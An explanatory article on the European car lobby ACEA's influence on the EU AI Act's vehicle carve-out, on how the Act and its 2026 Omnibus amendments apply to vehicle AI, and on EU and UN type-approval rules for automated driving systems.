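# ACEA, the European car industry lobby, and the EU AI Act

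## ACEA and what it asked for in the AI Act negotiations

The European Automobile Manufacturers' Association, known as ACEA after its French name, is the Brussels trade association for large makers of cars, vans, trucks and buses. It had 15 members in January 2021, three months before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). EUbusiness' *European Automobile Manufacturers Association* lists members including BMW, Renault, Volkswagen and the European arms of Ford, Honda, Hyundai and Toyota.

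ACEA reports its lobbying in the EU Transparency Register, the official list of organisations that try to influence the EU institutions. For 2020 it declared costs of €2.5 million to €2.75 million and 19 lobbyists, equal to 13 full-time posts. LobbyFacts' *Association des Constructeurs Européens d'Automobiles (ACEA)*, a data card drawn from the register, marks both figures as unusually high and possibly over-declared. It also lists 161 meetings with the Commission on all subjects. Companyweb's *Information about ACEA* gives a turnover of €16.5 million and 36.5 full-time staff for the association as a whole in 2024.

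Two other associations appear throughout this history. CLEPA represents parts suppliers, which CLEPA (2020) estimates account for about 75% of the value of an average car. It is a smaller lobby than ACEA, with declared costs of just under €1 million and about five full-time posts in 2022, according to LobbyFacts' *European Association Automotive Suppliers* (2024). VDA, the German Association of the Automotive Industry, represents both manufacturers and suppliers, but only in Germany. The three associations have close ties. Sigrid de Vries spoke for CLEPA as its secretary general when Just Auto covered the AI proposal in 2021, and Just Auto's *ACEA welcomes EU action plan for automotive sector* lists her as ACEA's director general. But the associations publish separately, so a CLEPA or VDA paper is not evidence of what ACEA asked for.

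### Type approval and high-risk AI

A carmaker may not sell a new model in the EU until a public authority has certified it. Regulation (EU) 2018/858 governs this procedure, called type approval. The maker applies to the approval authority of one member state with a file describing the vehicle. A technical service, usually a testing organisation that the authority has designated, performs or witnesses the tests. The authority also checks that the factory can keep building vehicles that match the approved type. If everything is in order, the authority issues a certificate that every member state must accept, and the maker then supplies each vehicle with a certificate of conformity. Market surveillance authorities also test vehicles already on the road, and if they find a serious risk or a breach, the maker must repair, withdraw or recall the vehicles. The Commission can order such measures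 across the EU and can fine the maker up to €30,000 per vehicle.

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk, and its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because Annex III lists its use, such as hiring or running critical infrastructure. It can also be high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that falls under certain EU product laws and needs a third-party assessment. The Commission's draft defined a safety component as a part that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. Providers of high-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and security. AI that steers or brakes a car fits the definition of a safety component, so without a special arrangement a carmaker would have had to meet two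 sets of rules for the same software.

### What ACEA asked for in 2020

The Commission opened the debate with a White Paper on AI on 19 February 2020, followed by a public consultation. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021) records that most respondents supported regulation. CLEPA responded in May, arguing against duplicate testing and certification. ACEA's position paper came later that year, after the Commission had announced a "horizontal" proposal (one law for all sectors) for the first quarter of 2021.

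According to the summary in Connected Automated Driving's *Position Paper*, ACEA wanted to explain how much AI mattered to the industry, in factories and above all in vehicles, with automated driving and driver assistance as examples. It also wanted to steer the coming rules in a "proportionate and flexible manner". The lawyer Lölfing, in *Impact of the EU's AI Act proposal on automated and autonomous vehicles*, quotes ACEA as advocating a "sectoral and light-touch approach".

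That phrase contains two separate requests: "sectoral" means that AI in cars should fall under vehicle law, and "light-touch" means that the rules should not be demanding. A legislator could grant the first but not the second by writing strict AI requirements into type approval. Neither the summary nor the quotation specifies the mechanism, such as a clause removing vehicles from the scope of the general law.

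CLEPA, the suppliers' association, was more explicit. In a paper adopted in December 2020, it accepted common principles for all sectors and asked for technical requirements for high-risk automotive AI to go into the existing vehicle framework. It argued against duplicating certification, testing and market surveillance, because this would add cost and could produce inconsistent results. The paper left open how strict the requirements should be, and on that point it is easier to reconcile with what the Commission went on to propose than ACEA's "light-touch" position is.

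### The proposal of April 2021

Article 2(2) of the Commission's proposal, published on 21 April 2021, already treated vehicles separately. It listed eight EU laws. If a high-risk AI system was a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, the only part of the AI Act that would apply was Article 84, which only required the Commission to evaluate and review the Act. Two of the eight laws govern cars and trucks: the type-approval regulation and the General Safety Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2019/2144), which sets the safety requirements vehicles must meet for approval. The other six cover aviation security, civil aviation, railways, marine equipment, farm and forestry vehicles, and two- and three-wheelers.

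As a condition of the exclusion, Recital 29, part of the explanatory preamble, provided for amendments to all eight laws. These would require the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account whenever it adopted further rules under those laws, "without interfering with existing governance, conformity assessment and enforcement mechanisms". For cars, Article 80 of the proposal inserted this duty into the type-approval regulation. Lölfing therefore expected the Act to affect the development of automated vehicles significantly, though indirectly, through later Commission rules. He thought some of the requirements would suit these vehicles poorly. For example, he doubted that the occupants of a self-driving car could oversee decisions that the car makes and carries out in real time.

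CLEPA immediately welcomed the Commission's April 2021 proposal. Its *Artificial Intelligence Regulation* repeated that AI requirements belonged in type approval and said CLEPA trusted Parliament and the Council, which would now amend and adopt the law, to "support the Commission's approach". No ACEA submission on the proposal has been found, and the next text on the Act bearing ACEA's name dates from almost two years later.

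### Parliament and the Council take up the text

The member states' governments worked on the proposal in the Council through the second half of 2021, and 18 of them sent written comments on its first 29 articles. The Slovenian presidency then circulated a first partial compromise. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) lists the main changes. The changes to Article 2 concern national security and research, and Article 6, on what counts as high-risk, was completely rewritten. The list has no entry on vehicles or transport law.

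Parliament's transport committee, which advises the committees in charge, also considered the subject. Its rapporteur, the Maltese Socialist Josianne Cutajar, wanted more protection for transport law than the Commission had offered. In European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Transport and Tourism* (2022), dated 29 March, she put avoiding "double/conflicting obligations on transport actors" first among her aims. She proposed a new recital under which the Act would apply to high-risk AI in transport only where sector law did not already cover it. She went further in a sentence she added to recital 29: "Transport sectoral legislation should prevail over this Regulation". She also wanted the sector laws amended only "if required", which would have weakened the only way the AI requirements could apply to cars.

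Her change to Article 2(2) was tidier and lasted longer. She replaced the names of the eight laws with a reference to Annex II, Section B. Section A of that annex listed laws that set general safety goals and leave much of the assessment to manufacturers and private bodies, such as those for machinery, toys and medical devices. Section B listed older-style laws, mostly for transport, that set detailed technical rules and require approval by public authorities.

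Cutajar wrote that her approach was "to give a voice to the transport sector". Her justification mentions a consultation phase but names no organisation, so it does not show whether ACEA took part. Her new description of an AI system follows the Council's text of November 2021 almost word for word, and the Section B formula may also have come from that text. The committee adopted her report on 12 July 2022 by 37 votes to four, with one abstention (Agence Europe, *Artificial intelligence, Josianne Cutajar's report for opinion adopted by European Parliament*, 2022).

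### The joint statement of fourteen industry groups

ACEA reappears in the *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act*, which is on the Bulgarian Industrial Association's website. Fourteen organisations signed it, including BusinessEurope, the software alliance BSA, Insurance Europe and MedTech Europe. The statement is undated, but Mangin's article about it, *AI Act, fourteen organisations from industry sector call on European Parliament*, appeared in issue 13129 of Agence Europe's daily bulletin. That was 138 issues after the July 2022 vote was covered in issue 12991. At five issues a week, allowing for holidays, the article dates from about February 2023. This fits the statement's content, since the signatories were addressing members of Parliament who had not yet settled their position.

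They asked Parliament to take more time and to hold to seven principles:

- keep the risk-based approach of the original proposal, with a definition of "high-risk" to match;
- divide responsibilities properly along the supply chain and leave room for contracts to do so;
- list only truly high-risk uses in Annex III;
- use a definition of AI that industry recognises, in line with the work of the OECD, the club of mostly rich economies;
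- give legal certainty about the Act's reach outside the EU;
- ensure that the Act "does not overlap or create competing obligations with existing legislation";
- avoid uncertainty for investment, trade and innovation.

The sixth principle is closest to ACEA's 2020 request, but groups in quite different positions could sign it. Medical devices and machinery were in Section A, where the high-risk rules would apply directly, so for MedTech Europe or the machine-tool makers of CECIMO, supporting the principle meant asking for a change. Cars were already in Section B, so for ACEA both the principle and the general plea not to stray far from the original proposal defended what the Commission had written. The statement does not mention vehicles, type approval or Article 2(2), and no more detailed ACEA document from the negotiations has surfaced.

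### What the car industry still disliked

The Council settled its position in December 2022 and Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023, according to VDA's *Artificial Intelligence Law*. The exclusion of vehicle law was still in place when the final negotiations began, but VDA was dissatisfied. On 17 July it published a press release titled *European AI Act threatens to complicate development and application of AI in vehicles*.

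The longer position paper, VDA's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, supports Article 2(2) and lists thirteen points for change. VDA wrote that the Act explicitly excluded type approval, and a few pages later that "all AI systems in and around the vehicle" could end up in the high-risk class. These statements are compatible because, under recital 29, the high-risk requirements could later enter vehicle law. The definition of high-risk would then determine how many of a car's functions they covered. VDA also expected that transferring the requirements into vehicle law would take a great deal of work.

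VDA argued hard for confining the term "safety component" to parts whose failure directly endangers people. It gave the example of a voice assistant that malfunctions and gives nonsensical answers, so that the driver starts arguing with it, drifts into oncoming traffic and crashes. VDA held that the assistant is not a safety component, because the crash would not have happened without the driver's reaction and existing guidelines on driver distraction already deal with the problem. This reasoning is convenient for manufacturers, but distraction is a foreseeable effect of a voice assistant in a car, and a regulator could equally treat it as part of the product's risk. VDA also thought it conceivable that the industry itself could determine which automotive components were high-risk.

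VDA also complained about the cost of third-party assessment, the requirements for training data, double regulation of cybersecurity, and human oversight. On human oversight, it shared Lölfing's worry about automated driving. It also wanted "critical infrastructure" to mean equipment outside the vehicle, such as AI-controlled traffic lights. VDA's views can't be taken as ACEA's, though ACEA had signed a plea for a narrower high-risk class a few months earlier.

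The manufacturers made the same argument outside the EU as in Brussels, that vehicle rules could deal with AI. In May 2023 CLEPA and OICA, the international organisation of motor vehicle manufacturers, submitted a paper to GRVA, the working party on automated vehicles of the UN Economic Commission for Europe. According to CLEPA and OICA's *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023), the OICA expert told the meeting that existing UN vehicle regulations were still effective for AI as vehicles then used it.

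The AI Act that Parliament and the Council adopted in 2024 kept the exclusion and used the Section B formula, with the annex now numbered Annex I. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, interprets this as leaving automotive AI primarily to sector law, though a few articles of the Act apply. Other wishes were not met. The final recital omits Cutajar's sentence about transport law prevailing and keeps the Commission's milder "without interfering". VDA had welcomed Parliament's removal of "property" from the definition of a safety component, but the final text restored the word.

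### Did ACEA win the carve-out?

Lölfing wrote that the Commission "followed the calls of industry associations" such as ACEA, and that Parliament and the Council had so far done the same. The timing is consistent with this, since ACEA asked for a sectoral approach in late 2020 and the Commission proposed one a few months later. But Lölfing cites only ACEA's request and the text that followed, and gives no evidence of how the Commission reached its decision.

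ACEA had the means to be heard, and it dealt regularly with the officials who write vehicle rules. *Scope of RMI Provisions in Regulation 2018/858*, an ACEA paper on access to repair information, describes a working group meeting in February 2020 at which the Commission presented its reading of the law and then reviewed that reading after discussion with the participants. The meeting fairly illustrates everyday influence, though it did not concern the AI Act. No record has surfaced that ties any of the 161 Commission meetings, or any meetings with members of Parliament on the AI Act, to the drafting of Article 2(2).

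The clause's scope is evidence that ACEA's lobbying does not fully explain it. The Commission treated aircraft, trains and ships exactly as it treated cars, although ACEA does not represent those industries. A car lobby might account for only two of the eight entries on the list. All eight fall under the older style of product law, in which public authorities apply detailed technical rules, and a second layer of AI assessment would have been awkward in each case. Each industry may have lobbied for its own entry, but the way the Commission sorted its own laws is a simpler explanation for the list.

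By 2021 the Commission also had good reason of its own to finish regulating automated vehicles within vehicle law, whether or not ACEA asked, because that work was well under way. Its industry department had studied how to approve such vehicles in the *Background paper on the vehicle assessment and certification needs*, apparently from November 2016, where officials conceded that type-approval tests can cover only a limited number of driving situations. The General Safety Regulation, which includes requirements for automated vehicles, followed in November 2019, before the White Paper on AI and a year before ACEA's position paper.

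The proposal gave ACEA the sectoral approach it had asked for, but did not guarantee that the approach would be light-touch. That depended on rules the Commission had yet to write, with all the high-risk requirements to consider.

The case for ACEA's influence is even weaker for the years after April 2021. There is no visible attempt to delete the clause, and a failed attempt would be the evidence that lobbying had saved it. The Council's list of main changes did not mention the subject, and the transport committee voted in the industry's favour by a large majority. ACEA's only known contribution in this period was to sign, with thirteen others, a principle that does not mention cars. It may have done much more in private meetings. The papers that could settle the matter are the Commission's internal drafts from the winter of 2020 to 2021, its departments' comments on them, and any minutes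 of talks with ACEA in those months.

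## How the AI Act applies to motor vehicles

Article 2(2) exempts makers of AI that steers or brakes a vehicle from almost all direct duties under the AI Act. The present wording dates from July 2026, when the AI Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act. The exemption doesn't cover other AI in a vehicle company, so a truck maker's recruitment software can be subject to more of the Act's requirements than its braking AI.

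### From classification to exclusion

The Act covers only AI systems, meaning systems that infer from their input how to produce predictions, decisions or other outputs. It probably would not cover an emergency brake that follows only fixed rules written by engineers.

An AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is a safety component of a vehicle, because type approval counts as the third-party assessment that the article requires. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret "safety component" to include any system that has a safety purpose or whose failure would be dangerous. The Commission gives the example of lane assistance, which a maker may sell as a comfort feature but which qualifies because it could steer unexpectedly and cause a collision. The guidelines are not binding, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation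 Decoded gives the end of 2026 as the target for the final version.

Section B of Annex I lists both vehicle laws. Under Article 2(2), only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 of the Act apply to high-risk AI in products covered by that section. Article 60a concerns testing, Articles 102 to 109 amend the product laws, and Articles 110 to 112 deal with collective consumer actions, systems already on the market and the Commission's reviews of the Act. Articles 57 to 59, on supervised test environments called regulatory sandboxes, will also apply, but only to the extent that vehicle law has integrated the high-risk requirements.

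The requirements in Articles 8 to 15 therefore do not bind the maker directly. The duties of providers, the companies that develop AI systems and market them under their own name, do not apply either. These include running a quality management system, keeping logs, monitoring systems after sale and reporting serious incidents. The duties of deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, and the AI Act's penalties in Article 99 also do not apply, so authorities have to rely on the sanctions in vehicle law.

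### What "taken into account" requires

Articles 107 and 109 of the AI Act add to the two vehicle laws a duty that the Commission proposed in 2021. When the Commission adopts certain further rules on AI safety components, the requirements of Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act "shall be taken into account".

This duty is weak. It falls on the Commission, not on manufacturers or approval authorities. It arises only when the Commission adopts new rules, and it sets no deadline for adopting them. It also leaves the result open, since the Commission could examine the requirement for human oversight, conclude that it does not suit a driverless vehicle, and leave it out.

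Because of the word "shall", the Commission must still consider the requirements, and a vehicle rule adopted without considering them would be open to legal challenge. Recital 27 of the Omnibus also states that Section B laws "will, in due course, incorporate requirements corresponding to" Articles 8 to 15. A recital cannot create a duty, but this one shows that legislators expected the requirements to be transferred into those laws, not just formally checked.

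Another weakness is the duty's limited reach. Article 109 attaches it to Article 11 of the General Safety Regulation, which deals with automated vehicles. Ordinary driver assistance is linked more loosely, through Article 107 and the type-approval regulation. The Omnibus addressed a similar problem in aviation law by adding the same wording to seven more articles, so that future aviation rules would fully cover the requirements, but it made no such correction for vehicles.

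Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that the formula refers to the requirements for high-risk systems but not to the obligations of providers and deployers. Even if the Commission copied all of Articles 8 to 15 into vehicle law, it would not have to add the AI Act's rules on quality management or incident reporting. Manufacturers would still be supervised through vehicle law's own factory checks and recalls, but Articles 107 and 109 do not oblige the Commission to make those checks cover AI.

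### What the AI Omnibus changed for vehicles

Before the Omnibus, Article 2(2) kept Article 6(1), Articles 102 to 109 and Article 112 applicable to motor vehicles. The Omnibus added to this list without changing the basic arrangement, and most of the additions matter little to manufacturers. For example, the right to bring collective actions over breaches of the Act is of little use to consumer groups when manufacturers have so few duties under it.

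Under Article 60a, which matters more, member states may now let companies test high-risk AI in Section B products under real-world conditions, which for vehicles means on roads, to check conformity with Articles 8 to 15. A state that wants to allow this must first adopt a framework and notify the Commission. The framework must require a testing plan agreed between the company and the competent authority, and ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights.

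The framework must also include most of the safeguards for other real-world AI tests, such as a time limit, informed consent from test subjects and qualified supervision. It need not include the rule that people must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, which would be hard to guarantee in a moving truck. Consent is also difficult on a public road because the Act defines a subject as someone "who participates in testing in real-world conditions", as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60a* page. A test driver clearly participates, but it is less clear that a pedestrian crossing the road does.

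Tests must comply with vehicle law, except that its requirements do not affect Article 60a "to the extent necessary to enable the testing". A national framework might therefore permit a test that vehicle law would otherwise prevent. Companies would be testing for conformity with requirements that do not yet bind them, which makes sense only if the Commission is going to write those requirements into vehicle law, as predicted in recital 27.

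The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety or property. A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Taylor Wessing expects fewer vehicle functions to count as high-risk as a result, after considerable uncertainty over whether almost any AI that affected how a vehicle operated would qualify.

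The change has limits, because both the definition and a new Article 6(1b) keep the test based on failure. AI that steers a vehicle remains a safety component, however its maker describes it. Maintenance software can also qualify, because the European Commission includes AI that detects wear in safety-related parts, which would cover a system that predicts when brake pads need replacing. The narrower definition is more likely to help with software that adjusts seats or improves fuel economy, provided that its failure endangers nobody.

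Article 2(2) covers only high-risk systems, so it does not cover a function that is not classed as high-risk. The AI Act's general rules, which are much lighter than the high-risk rules, then apply directly to the function and its manufacturer, as the voice assistant example below shows.

### Why machinery moved to Section B

Until July 2026, machinery was in Section A, so the maker of a high-risk AI safety component for an industrial robot would have had to follow both the AI Act's high-risk rules and the Machinery Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2023/1230). The European Union then moved machinery to Section B, where Article 2(2) applies as it does to vehicles. Its reasons, given in recital 42, were that the two laws might overlap and that the specific nature of the sector justified a simpler framework.

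Machinery got different terms. The Commission must adopt delegated acts (rules made under powers granted by a law) to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These acts must reflect Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, as well as Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73 on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. They must ensure a level of protection consistent with the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028. According to the recital, the deadline is meant to avoid a legal gap.

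Vehicle law has no counterpart to the deadline, provider duties or guaranteed level of protection set for machinery. Both industries now have a single set of rules, which vehicle makers had from the start. But only machine makers know that theirs will include most of the substance of the high-risk regime.

The AI Act applies to products still in Section A, such as toys and medical devices, but the Commission can limit overlapping requirements under a new Article 2(13) if it finds that a product law gives equivalent or higher protection. Vehicle makers do not need such a finding, because Article 2(2) keeps the high-risk rules from applying directly to vehicles even where vehicle law has no equivalent.

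### What happens in August 2028

Article 2(2) excludes vehicle systems from nearly all of the AI Act's rules. The common claim that the Act's high-risk duties will bind vehicle safety components from 2 August 2028 comes from reading Article 113 alone. Article 113 gives that date, as postponed by the Omnibus, for high-risk systems under "Article 6(1) and Annex I", and vehicles are in Annex I. But it only determines when the rules start for the systems they cover.

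The classification in Article 6(1) starts to apply to vehicles in August 2028, but it imposes no duties by itself. The Commission must already take the Act's AI requirements into account, because Articles 102 to 110 have applied since 27 July 2026. Manufacturers will have to meet such requirements in August 2028 only if the Commission has put them into vehicle law by then.

Academic work can give the same impression. The survey *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) correctly describes automated driving as high-risk and calls Chapters 3 and 8 of the Act particularly relevant. But for AI that drives the vehicle, Chapter 3 matters mainly as a source for future vehicle rules, and Chapter 8's duty to register systems in the EU database does not apply.

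### A truck maker's five systems

A company might build trucks with automatic emergency braking, a driver-attention camera and a voice assistant, and also use a robot in its factory and AI in recruitment.

A braking system that uses AI to prevent collisions is a safety component, so it is high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act. The manufacturer must obtain type approval and meet the technical rules for emergency braking, but the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply.

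The camera is harder to classify because the Act distinguishes fatigue, a physical state, from emotion. The European Commission gives the example of a camera that tracks a driver's face and eyes, warns of drowsiness and can bring the vehicle to a safe stop. It concludes that this is not high-risk emotion recognition, but that conclusion covers only the uses listed in Annex III. A system that can stop a truck is still a safety component, so it is high-risk under Article 6(1) and is regulated in the same way as the brakes.

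If the camera also infers anger or stress from the driver's face, it becomes an emotion recognition system, which Annex III lists as high-risk. A truck cab is a workplace, and since February 2025 Article 5 has prohibited AI that infers emotions at work. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, notes an exception for medical or safety reasons. The exception might cover a camera that detects rage to prevent a crash, but it would not cover one that reports drivers' moods to a fleet manager for staff appraisals.

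The AI Act does not make clear which rules apply when one camera is both a vehicle safety component and an emotion recognition system. Read literally, Article 2(2) would exclude the Annex III duties and even the Article 5 ban on monitoring workers' emotions, since Article 5 is not among the articles it keeps in force. The Omnibus addresses such double classification for Section A products but not for Section B. The better reading is that Article 2(2) removes only the consequences of classification under Article 6(1). Otherwise a company could avoid the ban by also using the camera for a safety function such as emergency braking. A cautious manufacturer would separate the two functions or leave out emotion recognition.

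A voice assistant that plays music and finds restaurants is not a safety component. VDA's example of a driver who crashes while arguing with one is still relevant, because Article 6(1b) covers systems whose failure would endanger health and safety. The European Commission requires more than a theoretical possibility of danger. This favours VDA's view for an ordinary assistant, but the same reasoning would not extend to one that can switch off the headlights.

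The ordinary in-car assistant is not high-risk, so Article 2(2) does not apply to it and the Act's transparency rules do. The company therefore has direct duties under the Act for the assistant that it does not have for the brakes. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) summarises Article 50 as requiring clear disclosure when people interact with AI or encounter AI-generated content. Providers must also mark synthetic audio, and those with assistants on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply.

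The European Commission considers a vision system a safety component if it detects a person in the factory robot's cell and triggers a stop. If the Machinery Regulation requires a third-party assessment, the system is high-risk, and its maker will have to follow the new machinery rules by August 2028. The truck company, as the user, no longer has the deployer duties it would have had under Section A. If it also uses the robot's camera to rate how fast employees work, that use is high-risk under Annex III and the AI Act applies directly. Monitoring purely for safety is not high-risk under Annex III.

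Recruitment software that ranks applicants is high-risk under Annex III. Article 2(2) does not change this, because it covers only systems classified under Article 6(1). From 2 December 2027, the supplier must meet the Act's duties for providers, and a truck company that uses the software must meet the duties for deployers. The truck company also becomes a provider if it sells the software under its own name or substantially modifies it. The software is still high-risk if a human recruiter makes the final choice, according to the European Commission, but a tool that only schedules interviews is not, because it performs a narrow procedural task.

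### Safety tests and fundamental rights

The main objection to the carve-out is that vehicle law tests whether a vehicle is safe, but not whether its AI respects fundamental rights such as privacy and equal treatment. The full title of *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), the General Safety Regulation, refers to general safety and the protection of vehicle occupants and vulnerable road users. The AI Act has a wider aim. Recital 37 of the Omnibus lists bias and a lack of transparency among the risks that the Act addresses to complement the product laws in Annex I. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that product law already deals with those risks.

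An emergency brake might detect most pedestrians well but often miss people in wheelchairs, which would be both a safety defect and unequal treatment. Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could affect safety or lead to discrimination. Under type approval, finding the problem depends on what the technical rules require testers to measure, and a test with a standard pedestrian dummy would miss it.

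*ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025), an academic submission, raises the question of which fundamental rights are relevant to each product law in Annex I. Privacy and non-discrimination are the obvious candidates for vehicles, because modern vehicles film their drivers and must recognise all kinds of people on the road. The exclusion also limits what the bodies that protect these rights can examine. Article 77 lets them obtain documentation on AI systems through market surveillance authorities. An equality body could use this power to examine the truck maker's recruitment tool, but not its pedestrian detection.

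The industry replies that an outside authority already certifies every vehicle type before sale, so a second assessment would only duplicate the work. This argument is strong as far as independent scrutiny is concerned. Among the systems listed in Annex III, the Omnibus provides for outside assessment bodies only for biometric ones, so the supplier of a recruitment tool can assess its own product. Some Section A manufacturers can also avoid an outside assessment if they apply harmonised standards, but truck makers cannot.

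An approval authority's independence does not answer the objection, which is about what the authority checks. The authority certifies a vehicle against the rules for that type of vehicle, so if those rules do not mention bias, a certificate provides no evidence about it.

Other laws fill part of the gap. Data protection law applies to vehicles regardless of Article 2(2), and the General Safety Regulation restricts the data that driver-attention systems may keep, so privacy is better protected than the objection suggests. Equal treatment is less well protected, and the exclusion could even hinder a manufacturer that wants to improve it. The Omnibus created Article 4a, which allows companies to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias. Before the text was final, Taylor Wessing warned that this permission might not carry over to vehicle law, and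 Article 2(2) does not include Article 4a among the articles that still apply. Article 10 now refers to Article 4a, so the Commission could bring the permission into vehicle law along with the requirement to look for bias. Until then, a manufacturer that wants to use such data to test its pedestrian detection has less legal certainty than the supplier of a recruitment tool.

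## How automated driving rules examine AI in cars

Vehicle law regulates AI most closely in vehicles that drive themselves. To sell one in the EU, a manufacturer needs approval under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets technical rules for automated driving systems. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task under defined conditions. The regulation covers transport within a predefined area or on a fixed route between two hubs, and automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to a parking space. Its requirements are the same whether engineers wrote the driving software by hand or trained it on data.

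### A driverless truck's route to approval

Suppose the truck maker in the earlier example develops a truck that drives itself between two depots. The company first defines the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system can drive, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. The truck must recognise the limits of this domain and stop safely when it reaches them. The company can make approval easier by narrowing the domain, for example by excluding snow, but the truck must then stop when it snows.

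The next step is the safety case, a documented argument that the truck poses no "unreasonable risk". The European Commission defines this as a higher overall risk to occupants and other road users than a manually driven vehicle would pose in a comparable service. The manufacturer sets its own numerical target, and a footnote suggests one death per ten million hours of operation. Test driving cannot confirm such a figure before launch, since 1,500 trucks each driving 4,000 hours a year would need about 20 months to cover ten million hours. The safety case therefore has to rely heavily on simulation and the analysis of individual scenarios. The manufacturer must also show that risk does not rise in any safety-relevant scenario, so a good record on open motorways cannot make up for poor handling of pedestrians.

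The approval authority, or a technical service acting for it, examines the safety case through spot checks. It checks whether the reasoning is logical, whether the system implements it and whether the manufacturer's tests cover enough scenarios. The most confidential analysis stays with the manufacturer, where assessors can inspect it. Assessors must be competent in two engineering standards, ISO 26262 on faults and ISO/PAS 21448 on dangers that arise without a fault, such as a camera missing a pedestrian in fog. The regulation does not require expertise in machine learning, which is a weakness if the car uses a trained model to perceive its surroundings.

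The authority also audits the company. The manufacturer must have a safety management system that covers design, testing, failure tracking and monitoring after sale, and must hold its suppliers to similar standards. The resulting certificate lasts at most three years. If the authority finds major failings that the manufacturer does not fix immediately, it must withdraw the certificate, and the truck may then lose its approval.

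Simulation can supplement physical tests but not replace them. The authority conducts or witnesses a minimum set of tests on a track and on the road, and it chooses the combinations of speed, road curvature and obstacles. When driving at up to 60 km/h in towns or on rural roads, the truck must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the truck need only slow by 20 km/h before impact. It must not brake hard for harmless objects such as a manhole lid.

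For a car that cuts in ahead of the truck, the regulation defines mathematically which crashes the system must prevent. It must avoid a collision if the time to collision at the moment of the cut-in is above

v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the difference in speed, β is the truck's maximum braking (6 m/s²), ρ is the 0.1 seconds before braking begins and τ is the 0.3 seconds the brakes take to reach full force. If the truck is travelling 50 km/h faster than the car, the threshold is 1.41 seconds. The requirement applies only if the car was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

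After approval, the manufacturer must report any serious crash without delay to the approval authorities, the market surveillance authorities and the Commission. It has a month to report certain other problems, such as the truck driving outside its domain or failing to reach a safe stop. It must also show in a yearly report that the truck's performance on the road matches what the authority assessed. Member states keep the right to regulate where and how driverless vehicles operate, so an approved truck may still need national permission to run.

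### The limit of 1,500 vehicles

Driverless vehicles entered EU law under a small-series scheme, whose technical requirements are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/2236* (2022). The scheme allows at most 1,500 registrations of each vehicle type per year across the EU. In *Small Series Limitation for Automated Vehicles*, the German digital association Bitkom objected while the rules were still in draft and asked for a higher limit and a timetable for ending it. The Commission missed its own July 2024 target for rules on unlimited series, and the British trade association techUK complained about this.

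In June 2024 the European Commission was planning to lift the limit for automated parking first, according to its *EU 2022/1426 & interpretation document and transition to large series* (2024). It did so on 3 March 2026 with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which adds the safety requirements it considered necessary before allowing valet parking in unlimited numbers. The amendment does not lift the limit for robotaxis or driverless trucks.

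A car using valet parking may drive no faster than 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with people or objects in its path, without the exceptions the cut-in formula allows. But the manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object" for several tests, which the European Commission defines as the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect. So if a system cannot detect crawling infants, the tests could use only larger objects, unless the authority uses its power to demand additional scenarios. The 2022 rules do at least call for special attention to children and prams in car parks.

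### The UN regulations

Much of Europe's vehicle law originates in Geneva, at the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Its working party GRVA drafts the rules on automated driving, and governments vote on them in committees of WP.29, the world forum for vehicle regulations. Countries that signed a 1958 agreement adopt UN regulations by a four-fifths majority and recognise each other's approvals. The EU votes on behalf of its member states. A separate 1998 agreement provides for global technical regulations for a wider group of countries, including the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Industry associations can submit papers and speak, but cannot vote.

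The EU can make a UN regulation compulsory by listing it in the General Safety Regulation, as the Commission chose to do for Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping. The European Commission's *Achievements and work ongoing* (2024) distinguishes Regulation 157, which applies to motorways, where the driver must be present but need not be engaged in driving, from Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance in a wide range of conditions, with the driver engaged and responsible throughout. Neither regulation limits the number of vehicles, so most drivers will encounter AI under rules that still rely on a human driver.

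WP.29 adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of UN Regulation 185 under the 1958 agreement and a parallel global technical regulation. An automated driving system (ADS) must be at least as safe as a competent human driver, and the manufacturer must prove this with a safety case, an audited safety management system and monitoring on the road. WP.29 also amended about ninety older regulations to suit vehicles with an ADS, including future designs without driver controls.

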